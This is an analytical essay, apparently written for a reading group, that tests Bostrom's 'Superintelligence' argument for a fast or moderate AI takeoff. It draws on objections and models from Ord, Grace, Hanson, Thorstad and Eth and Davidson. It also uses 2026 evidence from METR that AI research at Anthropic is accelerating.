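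He also makes a more specific argument about prediction. An ideal predictor uses Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior (how likely each hypothesis seemed beforehand) with new data. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A doctor who has worked this out cannot improve the estimate by thinking harder and needs another test.

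Benthall lists four ways to predict better: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, a better prior and better data. A calculation can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows. He thinks an agent cannot intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data. Only data has no upper bound, and the agent has to get it from the outside world. He concludes that a system could not cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own algorithms, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

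The limits are real, but Benthall does not show that a human-level system would be anywhere near them. Outside textbook examples, exact Bayesian calculation is usually impossible because there are far too many hypotheses to check, which leaves much room for better algorithms. For example, the faster method for multiplying matrices that an OpenAI model found in October 2026 needed no new observations of the world. A system could also build a successor with a better prior, based on everything earlier systems had learned. Bostrom's recalcitrance also covers gains from hardware and data as well as from algorithms (pp. 70–73), so the argument rules out at most one of these three sources of improvement. Its best point is that even a very intelligent system needs time to collect data.

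### Growth on which scale?

Whether growth counts as linear or exponential also depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, which is exponential growth.

The same problem came up in the reading group, where one participant asked whether a computer that is twice as powerful is twice as smart, because it can calculate twice as many square roots, or smarter by some fixed amount, because it can predict the folding of a slightly longer protein. If each additional unit of length doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units. Another participant argued on similar grounds that an exponential gain in computing power might bring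 a much smaller gain in solving practical problems such as scheduling.

This weakens Benthall's contrast between linear and exponential growth, and equally any claim that exponential growth is explosive in itself. Bostrom's classes avoid the problem because they measure the time between two landmarks, which is the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. The values of O, R and ρ do depend on the scale. Box 4 makes most sense if the variable I stands for speed, and Bostrom does describe the thousandfold gain in that box as speed superintelligence.

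Growth to infinity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm. The choice can still matter, however. For example, if a system's accuracy reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

### The time each improvement takes

Box 4 also assumes that improvement is continuous, so any gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time and proves that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

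Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if it grows without limit over successive cycles of improvement and infinitely many cycles fit into the time available. If every cycle takes six months, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite however large the gains are. The cycles therefore have to get shorter, and do so quickly enough. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time has no upper limit, and capability cannot reach infinity by any date. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even small, diminishing gains can add up to infinity within it.

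Ord illustrates this with a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If no cycle can take less than a month, speed never becomes infinite, but takeoff is still fast, with a thousandfold gain after about 51 months instead of 48 and a millionfold gain after about 61.

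Neither Bostrom nor Ord applies this idea to Box 4, but the calculation is simple. The table below shows capacity as a multiple of its crossover level. In the middle column, capacity grows in six-month steps, and each gain is calculated from the equation's values at the start of the step. In the last column, the system's contribution to the effort still changes only every six months, but recalcitrance falls continuously between those changes.

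| Months after crossover | Continuous (Bostrom) | Six-month steps | Only the system's effort updates in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 18 | Infinite | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 24 | – | 8.7 | 46 |
| 30 | – | 28 | 2.3 million |
| 36 | – | 222 | – |
| 42 | – | 11,600 | – |

In the middle column, capacity is only about four times its crossover level at 18 months, when Bostrom's formula reaches infinity. It passes a thousand times that level at the 42-month step, or at the 30-month step in the last column. Takeoff is still moderate in both cases, but people would have one or two more years to respond.

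The minimum cycle time depends on what the system is improving. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and that improving a model's initial training takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He thinks it very unlikely that cycle times could approach zero, and that growth could plausibly accelerate while they were falling and then settle into a faster exponential. He doesn't find this reassuring, because if AI made research just ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

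## Whether digital advantages imply a fast takeoff

Bostrom concludes that takeoff will probably be fast or moderate, though a slow one "cannot be excluded" (p. 77). This is consistent with a transition lasting either an afternoon or several years. The advantages of digital minds support his conclusion only if machines can quickly use those advantages to make further improvements.

Grace rebuilt the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, adding assumptions that the chapter seems to use without stating. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance falls or stays level while optimization power rises. Either growth then becomes explosive at once or crossover is already near. After crossover, the system's effort grows with its ability and recalcitrance does not rise much, so the whole passage takes somewhere between minutes and years. Grace did not think the argument worked, and she considered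 the step that leads to crossover the most controversial. Boiled down, it needs four premises:

1. Large gains lie unused when AI reaches human level.
2. AI comes to supply most of the effort that goes into improving it.
3. Faster or more numerous minds speed up research.
4. Recalcitrance does not rise too steeply.

### Unused hardware, content and algorithms

An overhang is a stock of existing resources that a system could exploit quickly on reaching human level. Bostrom describes three kinds (pp. 69–73). If programmers are slow to develop human-level software, computers may by then be powerful enough to run it very fast or in vast numbers of copies. A system that learns to read well could absorb much of what humanity has written. It might also find ready-made improvements to its algorithms, although Bostrom considers this less likely. He adds that a single missing insight might hold back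 an otherwise complete system, which would jump from below human level to far above it once someone found that insight (p. 69).

Grace objected that developers would use such gains earlier. A machine that reads extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was learning to read, and its developers would already have bought extra hardware if it were cheap and helpful. She was right about content, since developers trained language models on much of the web long before any model could match people at most intellectual work.

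One participant in the reading group replied that such a system would be superhuman as soon as its reasoning matched a person's, because it would already have the other advantages. The system would then have less distance to cover after reaching the human baseline, but there would also be one less reason to expect it to cover that distance quickly. Another participant suggested that a system might get almost nothing out of text until it passed some threshold of understanding, but admitted that the threshold would need an explanation.

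A better argument for a hardware overhang is that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers used for training can afterwards run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that a company able to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. This number rises with the scale of training. Under a common rule for efficient training, a developer with a hundred times the computation should train a model ten times as large, which leaves enough hardware to run ten times as many copies. A developer could therefore use every available chip for training and still have an overhang when training ended.

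But the previous model could be copied too, with much the same benefit. Copying would produce a sudden gain only if copies became far more useful at around human level than just below it. The first human-level system might also be expensive to run, and Bostrom allowed that it might need costly supercomputers. Eth and Davidson give the example of a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

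That number could grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends multiply the number of possible copies by 25 each year, which would turn 3,000 expert-equivalents into 75,000. Because this growth takes months, it supports a moderate takeoff better than a fast one.

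The argument that only a single insight is missing is the weakest of all because, as a comment in the reading group noted, one could say the same of any unfinished project.

### Can one project outgrow the world's help?

The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to become intelligent vastly faster than the rest of the world. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes his 2014 response to the book, in which he described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good modules. If so, he wrote, "there's no one place to improve it".

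Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued over this in 2008. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose work Bostrom draws on, expected a self-improving system to pull far ahead. Hanson asked why the same reasoning did not apply to other tools that help people make better tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had planned such a set of tools, yet his group never outgrew the economy around it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the process, the human brain, unchanged.

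Language models are evidence against Hanson's claim about modules. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation, write working code and translate, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. More computation and data improved many abilities at once. Language models are weaker evidence against Hanson's doubt about the rest of the world, because their developers relied on other people's chips, published research and writing.

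The reading group made the related complaint that people put more effort into promising projects all the time, yet none of those projects comes to rival the rest of the world. It also complained that the chapter gives no figures for how much optimization power would grow or how much would be needed to reach crossover.

A quick takeoff might not need a dominant project, though. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years. In this model, the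 whole economy takes off together. Hanson's doubt therefore weakens Bostrom's argument in the next chapter, that a single project could come to dominate, more than it weakens his claim about speed.

### Slow experiments and accumulated tools

Grace reports an objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster thought could not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. By Amdahl's law, if experiments that cannot be sped up take a tenth of a project's time, the project can become at most ten times as fast.

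How much this matters depends on the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms could shorten each training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the total time will stay under eight months, however many runs there are. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is twenty months. To shorten the runs, developers would have to give up some of the improvement in the models themselves. Davidson estimates that the need for training would multiply the time from automated AI research to strongly superhuman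 AI by a factor of one to three.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems using aids such as technological artifacts. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while techne has improved enormously and varies more from person to person. They infer that machines would take a long time to overtake human techne. But machines can read about existing techniques and use existing software from the beginning, so the argument applies mainly to tools that someone still has to invent and build.

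More minds may also be a poor substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model of automated research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, and separates how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. More efficient copies help only with the tasks that AI can already do. The experiments with teams of identical agents also suggest that adding minds has limited value, since each doubling of the team brought modest gains.

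### Do improvements get harder to find?

Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance near human level may be lower than it looks. He borrows a scale from Yudkowsky on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together, with far more room above Einstein than between the two (p. 70). On this scale, an AI that improved at a steady pace would seem stupid for a long time and then quickly pass the entire human range.

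A short distance on the scale can still take a long time to cross. Chess programs took thirty years to go from playing in amateur tournaments in 1967 to beating the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. The scale measures something like raw intelligence, and the gap between people is much wider on Jebari and Lundborg's measure, which includes tools.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are used up. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he notes that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

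Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but limited. He accepts that emulations, data and hardware will all improve, but sees no evidence that they will improve fast enough for long enough. He is less convincing about reading. He observes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that this has taken us only so far, but no single person has read all of it.

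Thorstad mainly disputes Box 4's assumption that outside effort was constant. He argues that effort rose, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware did too. The eighteenfold increase in effort, spread over about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last. But Bostrom measures recalcitrance per unit of capacity, not per doubling. On his definition, it fell by 43% with each doubling, not far from the 50% he assumed. If a machine's research effort doubled whenever its capacity did, that effort would grow much faster than the 14% rise in difficulty.

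Thorstad's other objection is stronger. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If a machine's research ability rose by only a fixed amount with each doubling of its hardware, the 14% would compound and eventually outweigh these gains. The dispute therefore depends on how research ability grows with computing power, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

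Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might create "a kind of wall" that human intelligence may also face. In that case, machines would be about as clever as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit would be just above human level, since humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. That suggests room for at least a hundredfold gain in efficiency. However, the estimate assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and the gap disappears if Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 is used instead.

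### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Eth and Davidson tried to measure how quickly AI research gets harder. They define r as the number of times AI software doubles in capacity for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

The research group Epoch estimated r for image recognition. It measured progress by the computation needed to train a system to a fixed standard, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these studies missed. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because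 past researchers had more and more hardware for experiments and might have made much less progress without it.

The table shows what their model implies if r stays constant and the first doubling takes a month, a figure they use for illustration.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
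| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 2.5 months |

Values of r from 0.5 to 2 cover slow and moderate takeoffs but not a fast one. With r at 2, a thousandfold gain within a week would require the first doubling to take about two days. A thousandfold gain in software might also fall well short of strong superintelligence.

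Eth and Davidson put the chance of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the outcome many times with different assumptions, and gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. These probabilities depend on judgements about the inputs, such as an initial speedup of between 2 and 32 times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing estimates of r rest on weak data and badly specified models. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort.

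### Has AI research reached crossover?

At crossover in Box 4, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, so capacity grows at twice its earlier rate. Progress at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, may have reached that speed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for eleven weeks and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

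The estimate comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

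If these numbers measure effort, Anthropic is somewhat short of crossover, which requires AI to account for half of the rate of progress. If that rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38%. The share is 51% using the top of the confidence interval and 23% using the figure for all developers. The true share may be higher, since AI was already helping before October 2025.

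However, duplicated work may mean that progress rises only with the square root of effort (a λ of 0.5 in Ord's terms). Doubling the pace would then take four times the effort, and AI could already be supplying well over half of the total. But Anthropic still depends on chips and published research from outside the company, which Bostrom counts as part of the world's contribution. Tasks with clear answers are also the easiest to train and test a model on, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

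Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is some evidence against a steep rise in recalcitrance, but one year is too short to tell the possible growth curves apart.

The next year should be more informative. Suppose that Anthropic did reach crossover in October 2026, and that equal rises in the benchmark index reflect equal percentage gains in capacity. Box 4 then predicts that progress will reach three times its old rate by mid-June 2027. If recalcitrance is constant instead, progress should not exceed twice its old rate.
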